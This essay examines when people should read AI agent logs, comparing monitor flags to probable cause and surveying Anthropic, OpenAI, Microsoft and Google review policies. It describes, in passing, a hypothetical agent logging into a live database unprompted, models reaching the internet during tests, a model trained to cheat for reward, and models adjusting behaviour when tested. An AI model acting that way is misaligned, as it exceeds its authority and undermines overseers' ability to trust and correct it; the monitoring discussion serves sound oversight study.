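# How much evidence should be required before people read AI agent logs

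## What does it mean to require cause before a person reads an agent's log?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file system, a browser or a command line. Software records each step in a log, also called a transcript or a trajectory, which is the main evidence of what the agent did. The largest AI companies now hold far more logs than their staff could read, so other software reads them and people open very few. Requiring cause, an idea from the law of search warrants, is one way to decide which logs people may open. A reviewer has to wait until a defined warning sign appears and meets a stated standard of evidence.

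Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks a coding agent to find out why a nightly import of orders keeps failing. The agent lists the project's folders and opens a settings file that contains the password to the live database. It opens an error file and finds the order that broke the import, which includes a shopper's name, home address and phone number. It searches the team's mailbox and opens an email in which a colleague explains last week's change to the database and also mentions that she will be away for an operation. Then it uses the password to log in to the live database, which nobody had told it to do, tries a fix, and reports that the import works again.

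| What the log records | Whose information it is |
|---|---|
| The engineer's instructions and follow-up questions | The engineer, as user |
| Folder names, source code, the database password | The shop, as employer |
| The error file, copied in when the agent opened it | The shopper |
| The email about the database change | The colleague, including a fact about her health |
| Every command and its result, including the login | The shop |
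| The agent's written reasoning, where the provider keeps it | Any of them, since it can repeat all of the above |

A chat log contains roughly what the user chose to type. An agent's log also contains whatever the agent opened while working, which neither the shopper nor the colleague had any say in. The login, the line a safety reviewer would most want to see, is in the same file as the news of the operation.

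### From monitor to reviewer

An automated monitor usually checks an agent's log first. The monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that scores logs for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. If the score is high enough, the monitor flags the log as possibly containing a violation. More software then filters the flags, and a person reads some of the remaining logs, a step called human review.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, uses the companies' own disclosures to describe the scale of this monitoring. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on the internal platform that staff use most. AI models filter and summarise those, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000. Human review can start quickly. When an OpenAI agent reached a chatbot outside the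 company, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, though the run continued for another two and a half hours.

In a chain like this, the flag is an automated guess about a log, and it only affects which logs a reviewer looks at first. A reviewer with access to the whole store can still open any other log, out of curiosity or to settle a grudge. A trigger is a rule that prevents this by setting a condition that must be met before a person may open a log at all. The condition might be a single flag, or a flag together with something else, such as a complaint from outside.

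### Probable cause and reasonable suspicion

American law has two established standards for how much evidence such a rule might require. One is probable cause, which the police normally have to show to get a warrant to search a home. The warrant requirement comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches.

The modern definition of probable cause comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Illinois v. Gates*. Police in Illinois had an anonymous letter that accused a married couple of dealing drugs and predicted that their car would be in Florida and the husband would fly down and drive it back. After a detective and federal agents confirmed that he flew down and saw the car head north, a judge issued a warrant, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car. The Court agreed that the letter alone would not have justified a warrant,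 but held that the letter and the confirmed travel together did, because a warrant requires only a "fair probability" that officers will find contraband or evidence of a crime where they plan to search.

Probable cause means that everything known, taken together, gives a fair chance of finding evidence of wrongdoing in the place to be searched. This is well short of proof. The justices rejected trial standards, including "more likely than not", and doubted that setting a numerical threshold would help.

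The Court did insist on reasons. If an officer swears only that he suspects and believes something, the judge has nothing to assess, and a judge who approves is only ratifying the officer's conclusion. A monitor's bare score has the same defect. "Suspicion: high" is a conclusion, whereas "at step 31 the agent logged in to the live database with a password that the task did not supply" is a fact that a second person can weigh. The Court also allowed an informant's good record to make up for a thin account of how he knew, and a detailed first-hand account to make up for doubts about the informant. Monitors could be treated similarly, so a brief flag might be enough from a monitor that has usually been right, while a flag from an untested monitor would need more detail.

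The lower standard, reasonable suspicion, goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). A Cleveland detective, Martin McFadden, watched two men take turns walking past the same shop window and peering in, roughly a dozen times, and conferring after each pass. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, stopped them and a third man, patted down their clothing and found two revolvers. The Court wrote that each act was perhaps innocent in itself, but that together they warranted a closer look. The National Constitution Center's *Terry v. Ohio*, a summary of the case, points out that McFadden probably did not have enough evidence for a warrant, though the Court found it was enough for a frisk. In the passage that became the test, reprinted in Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule*, the Court required an officer to point to "specific and articulable facts"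 and the rational inferences that follow from them, rather than a hunch.

The lower standard allowed McFadden only a limited search. The Court weighed the need for a search against the invasion it involved, and approved only a pat-down for weapons. McFadden reached inside a coat only after he had felt a gun, and when he felt no weapon on the third man, he didn't search him further. A rule for logs could work similarly, with weak evidence allowing a person to read a few steps and only strong evidence allowing them to read the rest.

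Justice William Douglas dissented, objecting that the lower standard gave police more power than a judge, who could not have authorised a search without probable cause. He also warned of constant pressure to water down constitutional guarantees. A company that adopts the lower standard for brief looks at an agent's log should expect similar pressure to allow longer ones.

### The warrant as a pattern

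A warrant requires more than sufficient evidence. According to Smith (2022), in the textbook chapter *Fourth Amendment*, the Constitution also requires an oath and a description of the place to be searched and the people or things to be seized. Courts have added that whoever issues the warrant must be independent of law enforcement. For logs, the useful requirements are a stated reason, approval by someone other than the searcher, a limit on what the searcher reads, and a record.

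In the shop's case, the ground would be the sentence about step 31. Someone has to write it down before anyone opens the log; otherwise a reviewer could write it afterwards from whatever turned up. The approver exists because police judge their own evidence generously when they are engaged in the "often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime," a phrase *Gates* quoted from an older case. An approver's independence depends partly on how they are paid. Smith cites a justice of the peace whom the Supreme Court did not consider neutral because the justice earned a fee for each warrant issued and nothing for a refusal. A company would recreate that problem if it rated its approvers by the number of violations they helped to catch.

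The limit would let the reviewer see the steps around the login but not the contents of the mailbox. The *Alabama Rules of Criminal Procedure* contain a typical record requirement. An officer who takes property must leave a copy of the warrant and an inventory, and promptly make a return that includes the inventory. This lets the person searched learn what happened and someone other than the officer check it.

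Some of this already exists at AI companies. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies to certain business customers of its most capable models. Under this policy, staff cannot read stored conversations by default, and the usual example of a reason to read one is a flag. Only a small set of approved reviewers may look, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The policy describes no separate person who approves each reading. Nobody swears to a monitor's score, so the process has no counterpart to the oath.

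### Where the likeness is loose

The Fourth Amendment restrains the state. In *Terry* (as reprinted by Oregon State University), the Court described the protection as freedom from "unreasonable governmental intrusion". An AI provider is a private company, which answers to its contracts, privacy law and its own policies. The Court also regarded the exclusion of illegally obtained evidence from trial as the only effective deterrent to police misconduct in criminal cases. When a provider closes an account, there is usually no trial and no judge to exclude the evidence. Improper reading has to be penalized some other way, which depends mostly on the access record and whoever audits it.

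The order of events also differs. A detective gathers facts outside a house before asking to search it, whereas a monitor reads the entire log to find cause for a person to read it. People disagree about whether that first reading already harms the user in some way. Sometimes no single log contains the cause. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Any one variation might look like noise, so the search would have to cover a pattern spread over hundreds of logs, while a warrant names a place.

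The suspect in a log review could be a person or the agent itself. At the shop, it could be the engineer, misusing the agent on purpose; Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases of people abusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It could be an intruder using the engineer's stolen credentials, in which case the reviewer is reading a victim's files to find the intruder. Or the agent may have decided on the login by itself, in which case every person whose information is in the log is a bystander. A log review may therefore intrude only on people who are not suspects, whereas a police search usually intrudes on the suspect.

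### Internal logs and customers' logs

The privacy at stake depends heavily on who runs the agent. The shop's log is a customer log because the shop uses a provider's model for its own business, and the provider's staff are strangers to the engineer, the colleague and the shopper. An internal log comes from an agent that the provider runs for its own work. In that case the provider is the employer and owns most of the files, although they can still contain a colleague's email. Many internal logs come from tests and training runs and may contain nothing about anyone's private life.

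After discovering that some of its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts without first having reason to suspect each one. The transcripts came from evaluations, training environments and subagents (helpers that another agent starts). A first pass searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The scan again found the four incidents that the company already knew about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended its offline monitoring, which checks logs after the event, to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

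The potential harm also differs. Internal agents help build the next models, and Pistillo and colleagues argue that a misaligned one, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could tamper with the training of its successors or sabotage safety evaluations. If they are right, the danger is greatest in the logs where the least privacy is at stake. Requiring cause protects little privacy in a test transcript, a great deal in a customer's log, and something in between in logs of the provider's own employees at work.

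### Conduct instead of motive

A trigger based on an agent's intentions, such as opening the log if the agent seems to be deceiving its user, would be difficult to apply because nobody can yet verify those intentions. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI companies cannot guarantee that their agents are aligned, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

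Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model, Hacker-Opus, to seek reward by cheating. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), standard alignment audits gave it much the same score as the version it was trained from. Monitors that examined the training run did far better. Of the environments where the model cheated at least 1% of the time, they marked 97% as significant or severe. This comparison somewhat overstates the monitors' advantage, because Hacker-Opus announced its cheating in its written reasoning, and a model that didn't would have been harder to catch. Still, the audits missed misbehaviour that was visible in the model's logs.

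Conduct is also easier to verify than apparent intent. A second person can confirm, even months later, that the agent used the password, but an auditor has no way to check a claim that "it appeared to be scheming". The same ground applies to every suspect, because the login is the same event whether the engineer, an intruder or the agent was behind it. The test in *Terry* was similarly whether the facts available to McFadden would have persuaded a person of reasonable caution, and he did not need to know what the men were thinking.

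A trigger based on conduct will raise false alarms. The agent at the shop may simply have taken the shortest route to a working import, as a hurried human engineer might have done, but the trigger will still lead a person to read its log. The trigger will also miss an agent that does harm through steps that all look ordinary.

### Privacy, time and harm

In *Terry*, the Supreme Court weighed the need for a search against the invasion it involved. For logs, the harm that a reading might prevent has to be weighed against the loss of privacy and also against reviewers' time, which is scarce. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at a company whose staff read about 50 transcripts a week. At that pace, the backlog would take almost two years to clear, though reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency.

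A stricter trigger protects privacy and saves time, but some logs that show harm go unread. When the queue is full, a looser trigger can also allow harm, because each false alarm delays the reading of logs that show real harm, and the agents in those logs may still be running.

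## Is privacy already lost when only software has read the log?

Software has read all of a log before anyone decides whether a person may read it. At the online shop, the monitor processed the shopper's home address and the email about the colleague's operation as well as the login at step 31. A rule that requires cause only for human readers is based on the assumption that the software's reading does the shopper and the colleague little or no harm.

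Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended that assumption in the *Washington Post* in December 2005, days after the press revealed that the National Security Agency had been intercepting Americans' communications without warrants. Posner wrote, in a passage reproduced by the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy, that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy." Computers search the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value. He argued that a computer is not sentient, and that its sifting protects privacy by keeping most of the material from intelligence officers. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005) answered that agencies tend to put everyone under surveillance simply because they can, which is a fair worry about any scanner that costs almost nothing to run.

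City Journal's *talking sense on spying* sided with Posner and objected to equating computer interception with surveillance, which would make probable cause a requirement. There is also a practical argument for this position, since the software's first pass produces the evidence needed to show probable cause.

The law professor Matthew Tokson used a similar observation for nearly the opposite purpose. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily disclose to someone else, such as a bank. In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011), Tokson pointed out that internet users expose virtually everything they do online to service providers, so the doctrine could leave all of it unprotected. But the provider's equipment usually handles this information without any employee seeing it. Tokson argued that passing data through a machine is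 different from disclosing it to a person, so users should keep their protection against the police.

A company that relies on Posner to justify scanning every log should also accept Tokson's point. If software doesn't intrude on the user by reading the log, it can't have ended the user's privacy by reading it either. The first employee to open the log is then the first person to intrude, and needs a reason for opening it.

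### The dog that only signals drugs

The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted something close to Posner's view for one kind of detector. In *United States v. Place* (1983), it held that letting a trained narcotics dog sniff a traveller's luggage was not a search. As Gorsuch (2016) explained in *United States v. Ackerman*, nobody had to open the luggage, and the dog could indicate only whether contraband was present. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the same reasoning to a dog that police walked around a stopped car. Nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing contraband, so a test that reveals only contraband does not infringe any legitimate privacy interest.

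The Court had reasoned similarly about a chemical test for cocaine in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Raggi (2024), in *United States v. Maher*, stressed that the agent would have learned little from a negative result, not even whether the powder was sugar or talc.

A monitor would resemble the dog if it gave only a yes or a no and discarded everything else, but many do more. Anthropic's models, for example, write summaries of flagged transcripts. If a summary mentioned the colleague's operation, a reviewer would learn about it just as they would from the email. The monitor also reads the whole log, whereas the dog stays outside the suitcase.

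Log-scanning software also differs from a drug dog in what it detects. Cocaine is contraband no matter who packed it, but an agent's use of a database password may be proper if someone authorised it in a meeting. A correct report that the agent used the password could therefore expose lawful work. A detector can also be wrong, a problem the Supreme Court considered for drug dogs in *Florida v. Harris* (2013).

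The computers in Posner's argument looked for names and phone numbers. In a commentary, the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, observed that an eavesdropper's intelligence matters because it determines the quality of the information flagged or kept. On that view, Posner's argument has weakened with time. A keyword filter would have missed the colleague's email, but a language model can infer from it that she is ill and write that down for someone else to read. His argument still works reasonably well for whatever the software discards.

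### Penalties and reports that no person checked

Software can also harm people without telling anyone what it read. In *Ackerman*, a filter at the internet provider AOL identified one image attached to a man's email as child sexual abuse material. AOL stopped the email and soon closed his account. In a similar case, *United States v. Tolbert* (2018), AOL's software blocked five emails, closed the account, saved a snapshot of it and sent reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports under federal law. No AOL employee had opened or read the emails.

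Files can pass through more than one automated system before a person looks at them. *United States v. Johnson* (Pan, 2026) describes how Google's system sent NCMEC nineteen reports about one user in October 2020. NCMEC's computers did some preliminary investigation, again without human input, and forwarded the results to a police task force. The first person known to have looked at any of the files was a detective, in December.

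These users did have the material, but automated reports can also be wrong. Thacker (2026), in *United States v. Lowers*, cites a case in which Facebook reported images that matched its list, but an FBI agent found that they did not meet the federal definition. Someone had presumably misjudged the original image, and the software then repeated the mistake.

Human review is a safeguard for a user who has been wrongly flagged. An engineer who loses access to a coding agent overnight, for example, would probably want somebody to read the log. Requiring cause before a person reads it doesn't help this engineer. A provider could address this separately by letting users request a human reading when they appeal, since they would be choosing to give up some of their own privacy. But nobody has asked the shopper and the colleague for permission, and their information is in the same log.

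### People who know they are watched

Users may also change their behavior because they know software is scanning them. The best-known measurements come from the period around June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the National Security Agency's surveillance. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles over 32 months and found that traffic fell by nearly 30% after the revelations. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google Trends to track 282 search terms in 11 countries, and found that people searched less for terms they might have expected to get them into trouble with the US government.

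Neither study isolates the effect of software. The news was about an agency with human analysts and state power, and readers may have feared the analysts more than the computers. The results do show that people can react to surveillance without knowing whether anyone has looked at them in particular. How far this applies to a company's monitor is uncertain. An engineer might keep an agent away from the team's mailbox, which could be sensible, or avoid asking it about a security flaw, which could leave the flaw in place.

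Self-censorship also requires knowing about the monitor. The shopper whose order broke the import did not know that an agent would open the error file, so the shopper had no chance to hold anything back.

### "Our employees can't see it"

Companies often promise customers that staff will not see their data. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026) distinguishes this from the stronger promise that the company's systems cannot see it. Software that scans a conversation has to unlock and read it, wherever the conversation is stored. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards both rely on software to read conversations and detect misuse without human review.

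The weaker promise may be enough if the software reads the text and keeps nothing. If a copy remains, someone else may open it later. In 2025, a court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have discarded, including ones users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and replies after processing each request, because it had never held their data. An attacker who breaks into a server could also read stored conversations, regardless of the company's rules on access.

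Schneier on Security's *Surveillance by Algorithm* argues that collection and analysis by computer can invade privacy even before a person looks. Its example is the British intelligence agency GCHQ, which collected millions of webcam images from innocent Yahoo users. Even if no analyst had looked at a given image, the person in it would have depended on the agency's restraint for as long as the image existed.

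This is the best objection to treating the software's reading as harmless, but it applies mainly to storage. A person who later reads the log still causes a further loss of privacy. American criminal courts have had to consider how large that loss is when deciding what a police officer learns by opening a file that software has already identified.

### When police open a file that software has matched

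The software in these cases compares hashes. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Nobody can reconstruct a picture from the string, but identical files always produce the same string and different files almost never do. At Google, a trained employee or contractor looks at an image once. If that person judges that it shows child sexual abuse, Google keeps the image's hash, and its software looks for the same hash among files that other users upload.

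The legal dispute is about the private-search doctrine. The Fourth Amendment does not bind private companies, so when a company has already searched something, police may repeat that search without a warrant. They may not go further. In *Jacobsen*, FedEx employees opened a damaged package and found white powder, and a federal agent could then reopen it. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), the recipients of misdirected films had read the explicit labels on the boxes. FBI agents went too far when they projected a film, because nobody had yet watched it.

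Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged through a hash match. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Sixth in *United States v. Miller* (2020) and the Eleventh in *United States v. Brillhart* (Newsom, 2026) allowed police to open matched files without one. The Ninth Circuit required a warrant in *United States v. Wilson* (Berzon, 2021), as did the Second (Raggi) and the Fourth (Thacker).

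| Ruling | What the software knew | Who looked | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch in *Ackerman*, 2016 | One of four images attached to an email matched | An NCMEC analyst, who opened the email and all four images | A search by a governmental body, going beyond AOL's |
| *Reddick*, 2018 | Files matched known hashes in Microsoft's system | Police | No warrant needed; opening the files only confirmed the match |
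| *United States v. Miller*, 2020 | Two images uploaded through Gmail matched | A detective | No warrant needed; the detective was virtually certain to learn nothing more |
| Berzon in *Wilson*, 2021 | Four email attachments matched, each with the category label "A1" | A task force agent | Warrant needed; conviction vacated |
| Raggi in *Maher*, 2024 | One file matched | A state police investigator | Warrant needed; conviction stood because police had acted in good faith |
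| Thacker in *Lowers*, March 2026 | 156 files matched, of which Google staff opened 31 | A detective, who opened at least three of the rest | Warrant needed; conviction stood because the later evidence was too remote from the search |
| Newsom in *Brillhart*, July 2026 | One file matched; Google staff had viewed three others | A police officer | No warrant needed |
| Pan in *Johnson*, July 2026 | About 220 files flagged, possibly on inexact matches | A detective, who at first opened three or four | Left undecided; conviction stood |

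Berzon compared the "A1" label, which gave the general age of the child and the general nature of the act, to the labels on the film boxes in *Walter*. By opening the attachments, the agent learned how many people were in each picture, roughly how old they were and exactly what was happening. He then used those details to get a warrant for the rest of the account.

Newsom thought that the comparison misunderstood the technology. A hash is computed from the same ones and zeros that form the picture, so a match shows that the user has the same file that a Google employee once examined. The opinion cites an estimate that two different sets of data share a hash less than once in a billion times. *Miller* quotes a far smaller chance, one in 2^63, or about one in 9.2 quintillion. Newsom thought that if the company's search had reached the file at all, an officer could look at it more closely than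 the company had.

The general accuracy of hashing doesn't show how well a particular company's system works. EPIC's *United States v. Miller*, a case summary from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, notes that neither Google nor the government had produced the algorithm used in that case. In *Lowers*, a government lawyer told the court that the odds against a false match were more than 9.2 quintillion to one, then conceded that no expert in the record had said so. Thacker also objected that the Google employee had looked at a stranger's copy of the file, and that this could not reduce the defendant's privacy in his own copy. Newsom answered that the match links the same file to the defendant's account.

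Newsom is more convincing about identification, and Berzon about how much a viewer learns. The choice between them is close for a known image, because someone once saw the same picture.

### A flag on text that nobody has seen

A language model that flags an agent's log has assessed it against a description of forbidden conduct. No employee has already read that log, or a copy of it in someone else's account, so a reviewer who opens it is not repeating anyone's search.

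Even the rulings that favour the police give little support for letting such a flag substitute for reading. Newsom relied on the earlier human review and expressly left open whether a private search requires human review at all. Pan knew of no court that had extended the doctrine to inexact matches, such as a slightly edited version of a known video. Extending it to a model's classification of a new conversation would go much further.

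The reviewer also learns far more from a log than an officer does from a matched picture. If the match is right, the picture is contraband and reveals little else. The shop's log has one suspicious login among dozens of ordinary steps, several of them about people who did nothing wrong. *Ackerman* is the closest case, because the filter had matched one attachment but the analyst opened the whole email and three other images, any of which could have been private and lawful. Gorsuch suggested that NCMEC might change its process so that analysts could go directly to the matched attachment, which for the shop's log would mean going directly to step 31.

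The courts that required a warrant still saw value in the software's work. Raggi thought that Google's match might well have established probable cause, which would have made the warrant easy to get. In a company, a flag can likewise be a reason to ask for permission to read the log. It would usually need more explanation than a hash match, because the approver has to judge whether the model's reasoning makes sense.

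Asking for approval before reading a log seems workable. According to Berzon, the San Diego task force that investigated Wilson now gets a warrant before opening any reported file that the provider has not viewed. The police in *Lowers* could easily have done the same, since the files had been in storage for more than seven months when the detective opened them. A running agent is more urgent, but software can pause it without anyone reading its log, which gives a reviewer time to ask for approval.

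## What must happen today before a provider's staff read a customer's log?

At the largest AI companies, software must usually flag something before staff read a customer's log. The companies set the conditions in their own policies, which differ on whether staff can read a log without a flag, who approves the reading, and whether the customer ever learns of it. None of the policies involves approval by a judge or anyone else outside the company. Anthropic and Google have both revised theirs since June 2026.

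The policy that covers the online shop's log depends on how the shop gets its agent. Anthropic's consumer rule covers personal Claude accounts, while a separate rule it introduced in June may cover businesses that use its most capable models. OpenAI's data controls apply if the shop buys OpenAI's models directly, and Microsoft's apply if it runs them in Microsoft's cloud. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets the terms for cloud customers, and Google's *Additional usage policies* sets them for developers who use its Gemini models directly.

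| Policy | Trigger | Approver | What staff may open | Record kept | Notice to the customer | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer plans | The user consents when giving feedback, or enforcing the Usage Policy requires a review | Not stated | Conversations, on a need-to-know basis | Not stated | Not stated | A separate rule covers chats that users share for training |
| Anthropic, most capable models, for businesses that had zero data retention | A "controlled access path", for example after a flag | Not stated | Prompts and replies from the past 30 days, and some older ones | A tamper-proof log of each access | Within two business days, for eligible customers who ask for the service | Some customers may keep zero data retention for now |
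| OpenAI, default | Not stated | Not stated | Abuse-monitoring logs from the past 30 days | Not stated | Not stated | Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | A classifier detects a possible violation | Not stated | The detected content | Not stated | In writing, before the arrangement begins | Applies only to particular customers and models |
| Microsoft | A flag, or a potentially abusive pattern of use | A team manager | Single requests, looked up by ID | Not stated | By email, once Microsoft has confirmed abuse | Approved customers can switch off human review |
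| Google Cloud, most Google models | A classifier detects suspicious activity | Not stated | Flagged prompts, kept for up to 90 days | An access log that customers can see | Staff may ask the customer for clarification | Customers with a master agreement are exempt |
| Google, Gemini API | A flag, or a project with consistently suspicious activity | Not stated | Flagged content, kept for 55 days | Staff must use an internal review platform | Staff may email the customer | Not stated |

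### Microsoft's approval procedure

Microsoft has the strictest written rule. Its reviewers can open prompts and replies "only when that data has already been flagged", or when it is part of a potentially abusive pattern of use. They look up individual requests by ID, which makes it hard to browse a customer's work. They must use a Secure Access Workstation, a locked-down computer for sensitive tasks, and get just-in-time approval, where a team manager grants access when a reviewer needs it. If the customer runs the model in the European Economic Area, the reviewers must be there too.

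This is the closest any of these companies comes to a warrant, since it has a reason, an approver and a limit. But the approver is a manager, who may share the team's interest in catching violations. The limit also works less well for agents than for chats, because an agent often sends its accumulated history back to the model at each step. The request in which it used the database password would probably also contain the shopper's address and the colleague's email, so a reviewer who opened only that request could see most of the log.

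As Microsoft described the process in 2025, software first scores patterns of use. Frequent or severe harmful content raises the score, as do repeated attempts to get around the model's safeguards, which Microsoft treats as a sign of intent. An AI model then reviews a sample of what the software flagged. People may step in when this automated review "does not meet applicable confidence thresholds" or is unavailable.

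Microsoft's staff read mainly the cases that its software could not classify with high confidence. This is nearly the reverse of probable cause, which lets the police search when a judge finds the evidence strong enough. Microsoft's approach saves reviewers' time and keeps some customers' logs from being read by a person. It also means that software may decide the other cases without human review, even when its high-confidence classification is wrong. Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse, and usually allows a chance to explain before it suspends the service, except in severe or recurring cases.

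Customers with very sensitive data can apply to have Microsoft switch off the storage and human review. They can confirm the change by checking that the "ContentLogging" setting in their account reads "false". Software may still check their requests, though Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. If the software finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask customers to accept human review again to reduce their risk of losing access.

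### Flags as an example

Anthropic's rule for its most capable models lets staff open a stored conversation only by a controlled route. A flag is just one reason for using that route, since the policy introduces flags with the words "for example". Anthropic also lists investigating an incident that affects the customer as a reason for access. If someone stole the shop's access key, staff could presumably open its logs without waiting for a flag.

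Under the consumer rule, staff can read a conversation only if the user agreed to share it as part of giving feedback, or if they need to review it to enforce the Usage Policy. For enforcement, only designated members of the Trust & Safety team may look. Requiring an enforcement purpose rules out reading from curiosity, but the rule doesn't specify how much evidence a reviewer needs.

Staff may read some chats without suspecting the user of anything. If a consumer lets Anthropic use their chats for training, a small number of model-training staff may have access to them, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Anthropic first removes the link to the user's ID and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Google's consumer terms are broader. A clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, allows employees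 or contractors to read conversations with Gemini Apps to improve Google's products, and asks users not to enter confidential information.

OpenAI's policy doesn't set a condition for opening one of its default logs. According to the policy, the logs exist to enforce OpenAI's rules and limit harmful uses. They can contain prompts, replies and the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if keeping them is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

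The conditions are clearer for customers who already had approval to keep their content out of these logs. OpenAI can withdraw that protection for a particular model and customer. If it does so under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read what a classifier has marked as a possible violation. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content encrypted, and nobody reads it unless the law requires it. Agents can run with zero data retention if they are built on OpenAI's general-purpose programming interface, but not if they are built on its dedicated agents interface.

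Google Cloud's rule depends on the model. For most of Google's own models, the company may log prompts after a classifier detects suspicious activity, and authorised employees may then assess the flagged prompts. Google may log all use of its "Google Frontier Models", but customers with a master agreement are exempt from human review. The category so far contains only a version of Gemini 4 with looser limits on cybersecurity work. For the most capable models from other companies, Google logs every prompt and reply for up to 30 days.

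That last group has grown quickly. In August, Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* listed only Anthropic's models and mentioned only Google's investigative software. By late November, the list included four families of OpenAI models, and the models' makers could also run investigative software on the logs. A shop that uses Claude Fable 5 through Google must also agree to share the data with Anthropic, so it has two companies' policies to check.

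### No published standard of evidence

None of the policies in the table specifies how likely a violation must be before staff may read a customer's log. Microsoft mentions confidence thresholds but doesn't give their values. The others use phrases such as "suspicious activity" or "potential harm", which could describe a chance of one in two or one in a thousand.

Most of these policies set no numerical threshold and require no approver. The Supreme Court set no number in *Gates* either, but it required stated facts and an independent judge. A company could give customers a fair idea of its standard by publishing how often its reviewers found a violation in the logs they opened. It could do this without publishing an exact threshold, which it might reasonably worry would help attackers stay just below it.

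### Why Anthropic keeps logs for 30 days

Under zero data retention, a provider normally stores no log that anyone could open later. Anthropic stopped offering it by default for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, and now keeps prompts and replies for 30 days. It explained that its classifiers can detect some attacks only by comparing requests over time, including best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion.

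This is a good reason to store logs for software to compare but a weaker one for people to read them, although somebody probably has to check what the software finds. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the policy with OpenAI's plan to look for patterns under zero data retention, where the company would receive only a narrow warning signal.

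Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models subject to the rule as of November, all from the Mythos and Fable families. Thirty-day retention is still the default, so the headline of a September trade-press report, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention, but only for their own internal business applications and for a limited time. Anthropic intends this as a transition to a new system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

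Anthropic's pages also differ on what it can keep after 30 days. Its retention policy lets it keep content that automated systems have flagged, while *Covered Models* lets it keep content "subject to a safety investigation". Both also make an exception for legal requirements. If the monitor flagged the shop's log by mistake and nobody investigated, Anthropic could keep the log under the first wording but would have to delete it under the second.

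The difference could affect a lot of logs. On Anthropic's main internal platform, people read only about one flagged transcript in 2,000. If the proportion is even roughly similar for customers' logs, people never investigate most of the flagged ones. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, an older page on business products in general, allows the company to keep flagged content for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If those periods also apply to the newest models, one false alarm could keep the news of the colleague's operation in storage for two years.

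### What the customer can find out

Eligible business customers can ask Anthropic for a record of each time its staff view their content. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, each view adds an entry to a feed that the customer can check. The entry gives the time, the message ID, the viewer's department and one of two reason codes. One code covers usage-policy and safety investigations, and the other covers incidents that affect the customer. The entry arrives within two business days and never includes the viewer's name.

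The message ID is the most useful part, because the shop could match it to its own records and find the exact request that somebody opened. The reason code is less informative, because "safety review" gives the type of inquiry but not the evidence behind it. The shop would know that someone in the Safeguards department had opened the message containing the login, but it would have to guess that the login was the reason. The shopper and the colleague would hear nothing unless the shop told them.

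The scheme covers the Claude API, Claude Code when used with an API key, and Anthropic's own platform on Amazon's cloud. It excludes consumer plans, Claude for Work, Claude for Enterprise, and models that customers use through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. It also excludes files and batches of requests sent through the API, as well as Cowork and Claude in Chrome, two agents that can work with a person's files or browser, where private information is especially likely to turn up. Companies that serve Claude to their own users can't enable the record either. If the shop rented its coding agent from such a company, it would probably never learn that Anthropic's staff had opened a log.

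Anthropic says the service "records access; it does not grant or restrict it." The customer's contract and the Usage Policies set the permitted reasons for access, which are the same for customers without the service. An empty feed means that nobody at Anthropic has viewed the covered content. Software may still have processed all of it, since automated processing doesn't create entries.

In June, Anthropic's *Access Transparency* had only the two reason codes, which applied both to viewing content and to preserving it beyond the normal period. Anthropic preserved content only after a person had viewed it. The current version adds two codes for preservation, one for policy investigations and one for reports of child sexual abuse, and an automated system can now start the process. Anthropic can therefore preserve content that no person has viewed, though the customer still gets an entry. Anthropic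 calls the set of codes closed, but promises to update the page if it adds one.

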